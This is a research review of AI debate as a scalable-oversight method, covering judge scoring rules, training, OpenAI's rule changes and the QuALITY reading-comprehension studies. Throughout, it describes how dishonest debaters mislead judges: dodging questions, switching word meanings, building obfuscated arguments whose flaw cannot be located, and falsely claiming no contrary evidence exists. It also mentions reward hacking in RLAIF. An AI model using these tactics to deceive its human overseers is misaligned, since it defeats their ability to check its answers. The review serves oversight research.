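Reporting 70% gives −0.88. Exaggerating to 90% gives −1.10, and retreating to 50% gives −1. The same holds for any belief. If the judge's true credence is *q*, the expected loss from reporting *r* instead is:

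*q* log₂(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The penalty for rounds is the same whatever the judge reports, so it doesn't affect the result. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

The penalty affects when a judge should stop. An honest judge with credence *q* expects a score of *q* log₂(*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), which gets closer to 0 as the judge becomes more certain. Another round is worth having if the judge expects it to raise this score by more than 0.05 bits.

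As an illustration with invented numbers, take a judge at 80% who thinks the next round will move them to 90% with probability 2/3 or down to 60% with probability 1/3. Stopping now gives an expected score of −0.722. Continuing gives, before the extra penalty:

2/3 × (−0.469) + 1/3 × (−0.971) = −0.636

The gain is about 0.09 bits, so the judge should continue. A second judge, at 95%, expects to reach 98% with probability 5/8 or fall to 90% with probability 3/8. Continuing would raise this judge's expected score from −0.286 to −0.264. That gain of about 0.02 is less than the penalty, so the judge should stop.

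In both cases the possible later credences average out to the present one, as they must, because a judge who expects to be more confident on average after the next round should be more confident already. This is a problem for the reasoning behind the 0.05 penalty. The New York researchers chose it because a judge at 90% would gain by accepting the penalty even if their confidence rose by only 2 points. Going from 90% to 92% raises the expected score by 0.07, but no judge can count on a rise. If the next round is equally likely to move the judge up or down, it has to move them by about 7.5 points either way to be worth the penalty. The rule therefore encouraged judges to stop sooner than its designers intended. Judges did often stop too soon, though the researchers suggest this was because judging another round takes effort.

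The interface helped judges use the rule without calculating logarithms by showing a bar graph of the score they would get if each answer were correct and they stopped at their current credences. Debaters were also scored, on the logarithm of the judge's final credence in their answer, but had no penalty for length. With a penalty, a debater who expected to lose could have gained by losing faster, perhaps by arguing badly.

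The proof that judges do best by reporting honestly assumes that they want the highest average score. Pay did not depend on the score, so the incentive came from a leaderboard and the researchers' request that judges try to maximise their average. A judge who cared only about finishing first might have reason to gamble on extreme credences. The rule also scores only the final credence, while the debaters see the judge's credence in every round. Michael and colleagues say that judges had no reason to misreport before the final round, but a judge might bluff to get better evidence. One tip from the group's feedback sessions was to threaten an AI debater with losing the vote unless it replied only with quotes.

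Average scores were lower than the accuracy figures might suggest. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions were all below −1, the score for reporting 50% and leaving at once. In human consultancies, judges picked the right answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24. Four rounds of penalties account for about 0.2 of that. Without them, judges would still have done no better than by reporting 50%, because some were very confident when they were wrong. A judge with the same accuracy who always reported 74% would have averaged −0.83 before penalties.

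### Feedback and practice

New York judges learned the correct answer as soon as a session ended, and then explained on the feedback form why they thought they had got it right or wrong. Judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters had separate leaderboards. The group met regularly to go over sessions that had gone badly.

Much of the advice from these meetings concerned consultancy, where the judge has no opposing debater to rely on. Judges learned to present the consultant with the best case they could make for the other answer, because even an honest consultant would then work harder to find evidence against it. They also learned to ask the consultant to extend particular quotes or to quote from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. With an AI consultant, a judge could ask for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave away the right answer. The group also advised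 consultants, suggesting, for example, that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence for the other side can say that the text contains none.

Khan and colleagues, by contrast, gave no feedback after the initial training, so that their judges would not keep learning during the experiment. The New York researchers gave feedback because they wanted to know how well debate works when everyone plays as well as possible, and they had only a limited number of sessions to get people to that level. They acknowledge that judges of deployed AI systems may not get such feedback, since nobody may know the answer. Withholding feedback keeps judges more consistent from week to week, which makes protocols easier to compare, but it may leave the judges less skilled than they could be.

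Feedback can also make a comparison uneven. The New York team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July. By then the judges had much more practice with human debates than with the new conditions, so the feedback sessions concentrated on the new conditions. Some of debate's lead over consultancy could come from this difference in practice. But the judges had more general experience by the time they started consultancy, and more coaching. Controlling statistically for who judged, as the researchers did, can't settle how the timing affected the results, because each judge's experience changed between February and July. Running all the conditions from the start, in random order, would avoid the problem.

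None of these studies reports comparing trained and untrained judges on the same debates, so the effect of training remains unmeasured. Khan and colleagues provide a small hint. They ran seven smaller experiments over five weeks before their main test, and accuracy in debates without interaction stayed between 86% and 92% in all of these and in the main test. That might mean that judges gained little from practice after training, but the researchers kept changing the debating models and used new questions each time. A direct test would not be expensive. A team could have new judges evaluate a set of finished transcripts, give feedback on each verdict to only half the judges, and then compare the two halves on new debates. The training set would have to cover several kinds of judging error, or the feedback would teach judges to avoid only one.

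### How much do judges differ?

The two best judges in New York were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Two judges of average accuracy would get all 36 right only about once in 500 attempts. But the researchers picked the best two after seeing the results, and in a group of 19 some people will do unusually well by luck.

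The paper's statistical model roughly separates skill from luck. Its estimates imply that in human debates, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 79%. This gap is useful but much smaller than the perfect record suggests. In AI consultancy, the corresponding figures are about 97% and 52%. These are less certain because they come from only 76 consultancies, but the gap is much wider than in human debates.

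Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with other judges. Accuracy varied more from judge to judge in consultancy than in debate, and most of the variation came from consultancies in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. This is plausible because a judge facing a dishonest consultant has to guess what is missing and ask for it, and some people are much better at that than others. In a debate, the opponent points out much of what is missing. The choice of judges can therefore change a comparison between protocols. Judges who are poor at questioning will probably do worse in consultancies than in debates, which exaggerates the benefit of debate, while skilled questioners would narrow the difference.

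Selecting judges does not eliminate carelessness either. In 38% of the human debates that the New York judges got wrong, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Khan and colleagues attributed 25% of the wrong verdicts in their debates partly to inattention. In another 4%, the judge's written explanation showed that they had picked the wrong answer by accident. Asking judges to confirm their choice would probably catch most of these slips.

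### Checking that participants read the debate

A researcher who hires 19 people and talks to them every week will notice if one stops trying, but researchers who recruit hundreds of strangers to take part once have to build checks on effort into the task.

In the Brown University study, participants read the instructions and then answered questions to show that they had understood the task. Next they judged a practice debate and immediately learned whether they were right. In the main debate, they had to read the speeches in order, spend a minimum time on each one and mark it as read before the next appeared. They could give a verdict only after the last speech. A final set of questions tested whether they had followed the story. The researchers excluded 31 of the 400 people who finished, for either failing the story questions or reading faster than 400 words a minute.

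Each check catches a different problem. Questions about the instructions identify people who have misunderstood the task, and a practice round lets participants make their first mistakes before their answers count. Minimum times stop participants from clicking straight through, although someone can leave the page open and look at something else. Questions about the story are better evidence that a participant read it, provided they don't hint at the verdict. For this reason, the attention check in the study of technologies was about an uncontroversial detail.

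The timing of the checks also matters, because excluding people for what they do during or after the main debate can bias the results. The Brown University researchers did this, and some of their debates contained manipulations such as extra length or technical jargon. If jargon made a debate harder to follow, more of its readers would fail the story questions and be excluded, leaving those who coped best. With 31 of 400 people excluded, this is unlikely to have changed the result much. A team can avoid this risk by excluding people based only on the practice round, or by reporting results with and without the exclusions. The results without exclusions are also useful because hurried and confused people rate the outputs of real AI systems too.

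Exclusion rates are hard to compare between studies because they can include people dropped for reasons unrelated to the quality of their responses. In the study of technologies, the researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, a loss of roughly a quarter. They excluded some people for failing the attention check or finishing too quickly. They removed others at random from groups that were too large, because they wanted similar numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic.

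### Participants who ask a chatbot

An online participant can also paste a debate into a chatbot and submit its verdict. The usual checks do little to prevent this, because a chatbot can answer questions about a story it has just been given, and a minimum reading time only delays the participant.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or any other source. The researchers had to rely on participants' honesty, but the data allow an indirect check. Before reading anything, participants did no better than chance, while language models without an assigned belief were right 79.6% of the time on the same kind of questions. If many participants had asked a chatbot first, they would probably have been right well over half the time. After the main debates, participants were right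 57.6% of the time, while the five commercial models tested as judges without an assigned belief were right 79% to 96% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that most participants copied the models' verdicts.

A smaller amount of copying could go unnoticed. If one participant in ten asked a model that is right 90% of the time, and those participants would have been right 55% of the time on their own, the group's accuracy would rise by 3.5 points. That is enough to change a close comparison between two protocols if people cheated more in one than in the other. They may well be more tempted to cheat in a debate, which is a finished text that is easy to paste into a model, than in a consultancy, which is a conversation.

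Participants who delegated their decisions to a chatbot could cause a more specific problem for the Brown University study. Before showing the manipulated debates to people, the researchers tested them on six language models and kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. These participants would therefore be passing the decision to the kind of judge the researchers had used to select the debates. With enough such participants, an effect on language models could look like an effect on people.

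Judges could still find a hidden story by searching the web for a verified quote, because the QuALITY stories are all online. The New York researchers knew their judges personally and paid them by the hour, which removes most of the motive to look. A team using strangers could supervise sessions or block copying from the page, but the sample would be smaller or more expensive.

Chatbots may also make written explanations a less reliable way to select judges. Khan and colleagues, whose work ran from November 2023 to January 2024, chose judges partly for the quality of their written explanations. A team using the same filter now might favour applicants who had a chatbot write the explanation. Asking applicants to explain a verdict aloud, and then questioning them about it, would be a safer test.

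## What went wrong in OpenAI's first human debates, and how did the rules change?

Better judges did not fix the problems in OpenAI's first debates, so in late 2019 the team began changing the rules. Barnes and colleagues had started with a game close to the one Irving and colleagues proposed, with free-text turns of up to 350 characters. A year later, debaters picked single claims to dispute, gave up part of their score to continue, and questioned earlier versions of each other. The team made most of these changes to counter tricks that had helped dishonest debaters.

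### The 90% target

When the team still planned to use Mechanical Turk workers, it intended to compare judges' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. The team later replaced this comparison with a target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes.

Debate can improve judges' accuracy and still not be good enough. If it raised accuracy from 55% to 65%, for example, the liar would still win about a third of the time, and a system trained on those verdicts would often be rewarded for lying. In theory, an honest debater can always point the judge to the flaw in a false argument, so honesty should win nearly every time. The team wanted to see that advantage in practice, and wanted the debaters to feel that the dishonest side had the harder job.

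The target is also quick to test. If a set of rules gives 90% accuracy, judges will get three or more of ten debates wrong only about 7% of the time, so a team that sees three wrong verdicts can start looking for the cause. By comparison, telling 60% accuracy from 70% would take hundreds of judgments in each group. Ten debates are less useful for confirming success, because judges with 70% accuracy will still make at most one mistake about 15% of the time.

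The team ran debates, and when the debates failed, they tried to state the problem precisely, with examples or a theoretical model. Then they designed a rule to fix it and worked out how people could follow that rule. If debates began to work reliably, the team planned to try to break them with harder questions, more debates, hostile testers from inside and outside the team, and perhaps a bounty. Finding a dishonest strategy that nobody could stop would also have been useful, because developers would then know that the same thing might happen with AI systems.

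Barnes and colleagues describe failures and fixes but give no success rates, so readers can't tell how much each rule helped or whether judges did better than they would have with one expert's explanation. They also tested the rules mostly on themselves, using a handful of physics questions, so the rules may suit only those players and problems. This is a sensible way to find faults quickly, but it provides little evidence that a fix works.

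### Dodging and steering

When debates were in free text, a dishonest debater could avoid answering questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to know what that meant, and asked the honest debater a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions and objections were still open. Often the two sides repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

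A dishonest debater could also control how the judge thought about the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then saying only true things within that framework. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking the framework seemed to do worse than one who could present their own case. The team worried too about the advantage of speaking first or last, and about a known imbalance between attack and defence in competitive policy debate. So they wanted both debaters to move at the same time, make a constructive argument, and have a chance to attack the other's argument.

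*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in AI training, where a weaker model judged a stronger one. Learning to convince the judge of the true solution appeared considerably harder than learning to point out mistakes in a flawed one. The experiment had no human judges, but it suggests that the OpenAI team was right to worry about a debater who only has to attack.

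### One claim at a time

To stop the dodging, the team made debaters narrow their disagreement to one claim, a process called recursion. Under the rules of late 2019, a debate went like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument made up of two to four claims. The argument, together with the statement it supports, can be at most 250 characters long.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, with a limit of 250 characters for all their objections together.
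3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When no challenged objections are left, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the final round. That debater wins the whole debate.

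The judge reads at most about 1,000 characters per round, which takes less than a minute and leaves most of the ten minutes for thinking. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue in step 4, since an honest debater who can win under that rule should also win under fairer ones.

The judge knew that exactly one debater was honest throughout, so a debater caught in a clear lie should lose, and the judge could accept any claim both sides agreed on. This is easier than weighing two whole arguments. Two AI systems might both lie. Honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every liar, but the team conceded that a system in training might get little reward for lying less, which would make honesty harder to learn.

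Recursion made the exact wording of each claim very important, and debaters could seldom define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters. For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the total into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice, and if it doesn't, the second count is wrong. The debater can wait to see which error the opponent points out, then choose the meaning that avoids it.

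### What is the iceberg's displacement?

The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg that had a large air bubble inside it and was floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

Displacement here is the volume the iceberg takes up below the waterline. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air in it, or only the ice. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so losing the air barely changes the displacement of the ice and air together. But the ice alone takes up more room below the waterline, because it now floats lower.

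| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and air | No | Yes |
| Ice only | Yes | Not necessarily |

The argument works only if a single meaning has a "yes" in both columns, and neither does. If the honest debater says the displacement doesn't increase, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant only the ice. If the honest debater says the water won't spill over, the dishonest debater can go back to talking about the whole iceberg. The honest debater could explain the switch to the judge, but the explanation is hard to follow and uses up much of a small character limit, and the team found that it didn't work reliably. The judge also couldn't rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

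The team's solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know which objection came later, so it can't adapt its answer to it. For example, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to ice and air or only to ice. If the copy says only ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If it says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it answers inconsistently, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A copy that refuses to answer is harder to deal with, but the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion.

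Questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long. A debater could ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This took place outside the main debate, so the judge spent time only on the exchanges a debater quoted.

In theory, cross-examination also extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. This result assumes an idealised model in which debaters have unlimited computing power. For example, the debate might be about a very long computation whose memory at each step is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and gives a short description of the memory at the halfway point. Many exact states fit that description. Some could follow from the start and others could lead to the false result, so the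 honest debater can't say which half contains the error. With cross-examination, a copy of the dishonest debater, made before the debate divides, has to answer questions about single digits of the memory without knowing which half is in dispute. If its answers are consistent, they determine one exact state, and the honest debater can keep halving the computation until a single false step remains.

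The practical evidence for cross-examination is weaker. Barnes and colleagues say it seemed to help and looked promising in several examples, but they don't report a comparison of debates with and without it.

### Copying a person

Researchers can save a copy of a language model at any point in a debate but can't do this with a person, so the team needed rules that would give human debaters the same incentives.

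One method was backtracking. Debaters told each other as much as possible about what they meant. If an answer in cross-examination still surprised the questioner, both went back to the round in which the disputed statement appeared. The debater who made it confirmed what it meant, and they replayed the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack forever. The team thought it reasonable to ask for good faith because it was trying to imitate a mechanism that AI systems could follow without it.

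The other method, which the researchers had not tested when they described it, used teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of an earlier statement to suit his current argument. She asks a question about it. Bob answers, and so does his partner, who comes back and reads the debate only up to the original statement. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. If Bob is honest, he and his partner should give much the same answer, so the guess should be no better than chance.

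A reader soon found a flaw in this. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should make a challenge, whether or not it suspects anything. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano published a simpler version in *Debate update*. The absent partner, who has seen nothing after the original statement, answers the question, and the answer becomes part of the debate. This removes the gamble and rewards debaters for writing clear notes to their partners.

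### More repairs

By then the team had found several more problems and changed the rules again:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| Each claim is true, but together they are misleading | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Continuing to another round costs a debater a small part of their score |
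| The honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false | Both debaters judge each claim on the assumption that the opponent's earlier claims are true |
| The physics question itself is unclear | A third person with no more physics than the judge, who sees neither the debate nor the answer, says what the question means |

They also changed the scoring to deal with claims that are only probably true, by having debaters maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the truth the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score like the one the New York team later used for its judges, the dishonest debater gains about 0.03 bits over the honest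 one when the claim is true but loses about 7.6 bits when it is false, so the honest debater comes out 0.12 bits ahead on average.

Judges were again a problem. People recruited through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team began accepting only those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

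### A flaw that nobody can find

None of these rules helps when neither debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument in which almost every step is sound. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error, but can't find it. Cross-examination doesn't help, because a copy of the opponent doesn't know where the error is either.

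Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. Mathematicians can show that it has prime factors smaller than itself without finding any of them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, arguing that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect debate to fail on this example, because the honest debater could explain that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. It is harder to see what is suspicious about other arguments built on the same principle.

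Formal logic gives a general recipe. Suppose that *F* is false and the dishonest debater has to defend it. The debater picks an unrelated statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and argues:

(1) *A*

(2) *A* ⇒ *F*

Together these imply *F*, and exactly one of them is false. If *A* is true, it is (2), and if *A* is false, it is (1). Knowing that *F* is false doesn't help the honest debater to choose between them. To defend (1), the dishonest debater picks another such statement, *B*, and argues:

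(1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*

(1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

If *A* is true, both of these hold. If *A* is false, exactly one fails, depending on whether *B* is true. The debater can defend (2) in the same way with a third statement. There are now four steps, and exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. After *d* rounds of splitting there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> steps, so a debate that follows one line at random reaches the false step with probability 1/2<sup>*d*</sup>, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds.

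An honest argument can look almost exactly like this to the judge. It may also be long and depend on every one of its many steps, so a dishonest opponent can say there must be an error somewhere. The team partly wrote out honest arguments for comparison, and these already contained about 30 claims when less than half complete. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which is probably too much to ask.

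Barnes had already run into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't say where. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but would then have been comparing two whole arguments, which the team had been trying to avoid.

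As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The evidence is that they had difficulty finding the flaws themselves. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was that they had not done so systematically. Someone who knew more physics, or had more time, might have found the errors.

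Another reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each could search the other's for contradictions and unsupported claims. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. The original hope was that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are far too long to write down, by examining only a small part of each argument. If the honest debater's computing power is limited, the class of questions debate can settle shrinks from NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can also make random choices.

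### Can better rules solve it?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the main theoretical reply in 2025 with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The estimator can express doubt about an argument without knowing which step is false. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest opponent's, provided that certain stability assumptions hold.

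An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors in the estimates for its steps don't change the conclusion. The logical recipe above produces arguments that are as unstable as possible, since a 1-in-1,024 doubt about each step is enough to hide a false conclusion. Some honest arguments are just as unstable, including long derivations in which every step has to hold, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. An honest debater would need a more stable argument for the same answer, perhaps one that draws on several independent lines of evidence. The theorem doesn't establish how often human experts or AI systems can find one.

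Later experiments with people have done little to answer this. The New York team went back to free text and let the judge comment and ask questions between rounds. Bowman describes the related plan for debates between AI systems as "human-moderated". A judge who can press a debater for an answer serves some of the purpose that recursion served in OpenAI's debates. Obfuscation is also harder when the questions are about a short story, because both debaters have read the whole text and can usually find the passage that contradicts a false claim. Michael and colleagues say they have not shown that debate can extract everything the debaters know. They add that on some questions the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, ending in stalemate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026), by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, is also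 about free-form debate.

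## Why did debate fail on one set of reading questions in 2022 and succeed in 2023?

Two studies in 2022 tested debate on questions from the QuALITY dataset and found that it did not help. A year later, some of the same researchers at New York University tried again on the same dataset, and judges did better with a debate than with a consultant. The researchers had changed the debaters, the judges, the rules and the comparison condition, so it takes some work to see which change made the difference.

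### One turn, then two

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing website Upwork. A writer read the whole story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three verbatim excerpts. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct, though someone who has read the story usually knows. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

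The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the full story, which they saw alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. On about half of the questions, QuALITY's timed and untimed readers had both picked out the same wrong answer as tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

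Many judges seem to have barely read the arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words and take more than 40 seconds to read, but the median judge took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because the median judge got 89% of the catch trials right. These made up about one question in ten, and in each the researchers had attached an argument or excerpt from a different question to the wrong answer. More time didn't help much either, since pilot judges did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120.

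The researchers suspected that the arguments were unhelpful because neither writer had to answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they had new writers add a counter-argument to each of the original arguments. They also replaced the judges. They tried out 32 freelancers, kept the most accurate 16, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment, again with the full story on the screen. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain if unsure. Bonuses at first made abstaining worthwhile only for judges who were less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. These are the results after the counter-arguments:

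| What judges saw besides the story | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Excerpts | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to how often judges were right. Poor writing doesn't explain this. The researchers read all the arguments for four stories and gave each kind an average of more than 7 out of 10. They also found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

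One of the questions suggests that the failed debates needed more rounds. It asked for the main concern of an alien ship, and the correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters. Its defender argued that the "masters" were probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives undamaged. The counter-argument pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In a longer debate, the dishonest debater would have had to find a quote about them or explain why there wasn't one. This exchange ended with the counter-argument, and a judge who wanted to settle the matter could search the story instead.

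### The New York debates

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge and let the debate run for as long as the judge wanted. A session went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and states a probability for each.
2. The two debaters write opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge reads both speeches and gives new probabilities, then either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty to continue. The judge can also comment and ask questions, and the debaters see the probabilities.
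4. If the debate continues, one debater replies, and then the other. Step 3 then repeats.

Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including at most 250 characters of verified quotes. The researchers ran debates and consultancies with human experts, and then both again with GPT-4 as the expert. The judges were always people. There were 413 sessions:

| Condition | Sessions | Judges right | Average rounds |
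|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

If debate and consultancy with human experts were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. This is fairly weak evidence, and the judges had practised the two conditions at different times. Accuracy with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from accuracy in either human condition.

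Most of the judges' errors in human consultancies came from dishonest consultants, who deceived their judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if honest and dishonest consultancies were about equally common, judges were right nearly 90% of the time when the consultant was honest. Consultants quoted 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, and their sessions lasted longer, so they did not succeed by withholding quotes altogether. Judges of debates saw less of the story but understood it better, presumably because two debaters with opposite aims chose what they saw.

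GPT-4 was an unconvincing consultant when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie, but an honest consultant can never quite remove their doubts. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in human debates, and judges thought GPT-4 engaged much less with its opponent's arguments. With more skilled experts, accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

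### Models that argue better

Khan and colleagues found a clearer result with models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of every speech. Another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the highest-rated version went into the debate. They did this for both sides, so they didn't need to know which answer was correct.

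In the main test, people made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment with 24 other questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Debate's 28-point gain over that 60% is approximate because one set of questions may have been easier to guess.

Judges could also tell fairly well when their verdicts were reliable. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

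Selecting the most persuasive speech may have helped, but debate also did better than consultancy without it. Khan and colleagues' first experiment did not select among speeches, and it used GPT-4 with the same long context window as in New York, where debate had shown no advantage. Judges who read the debates without taking part were right in at least 86% of them, and did better than in consultancies. The prompts, the questions and the judges all differed from those in New York, so any of them could explain the better result.

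### What changed between failure and success

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters and researchers; also GPT-4 | Language models |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | As many as the judge wants | 3 |
| Judge's view of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Quotes only | Quotes only |
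| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In half of the conditions |
| Verbatim quotes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer options | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feedback on accuracy | After each question | After each question in the main task | After each session | In training only |
| Comparison | Story and excerpts | Story and excerpts | Consultancy | Consultancy, and no help at all |

Verbatim quotes and the number of answer options can't explain the difference, because they were the same throughout. Feedback is also an unlikely explanation, since arguments did not help the 2022 judges even though they had it, and debate did well when Khan and colleagues withheld it.

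The judge's ability to ask questions seems a more promising explanation, though debate can succeed on QuALITY without it. Questions may help when debaters are confused about what the judge needs. Without them, a judge can misunderstand the question being debated and nobody will notice, as happened in OpenAI's early trials. In New York pilot debates without a judge's comments, debaters repeated points because they couldn't tell whether they had dealt with them, and honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. But when Khan and colleagues had people judge some debates from a finished transcript and take part in others, accuracy was the same.

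More rounds don't seem to explain the later success either, although most of the direct evidence comes from language models acting as judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and got the best results from model judges after one or two. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan reports that a single turn, in which neither debater saw the other's speech, helped a model judge that couldn't read the story. The judge was right 73.1% of the time with the speeches, compared with 67.2% for a judge given only the question and answers. After training, the figures were 77.7% and 67.0%.

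Michael and colleagues also argue that letting the judge ask for more rounds may make the opening speech more honest, even if the debate ends there, because the debater knows that another round could expose any lie. Debaters in 2022 faced at most one reply, written by someone else, and never had to answer it. The 2024 self-play study offers some support for the idea that incentives shape the speeches. In its single-turn experiments, judges always read two opposing speeches, but they were more accurate when the models had trained to win debates than when they had trained as consultants. No study has compared a fixed limit with an open-ended debate while keeping everything else the same, but Khan and colleagues' debates succeeded with a fixed limit of three rounds.

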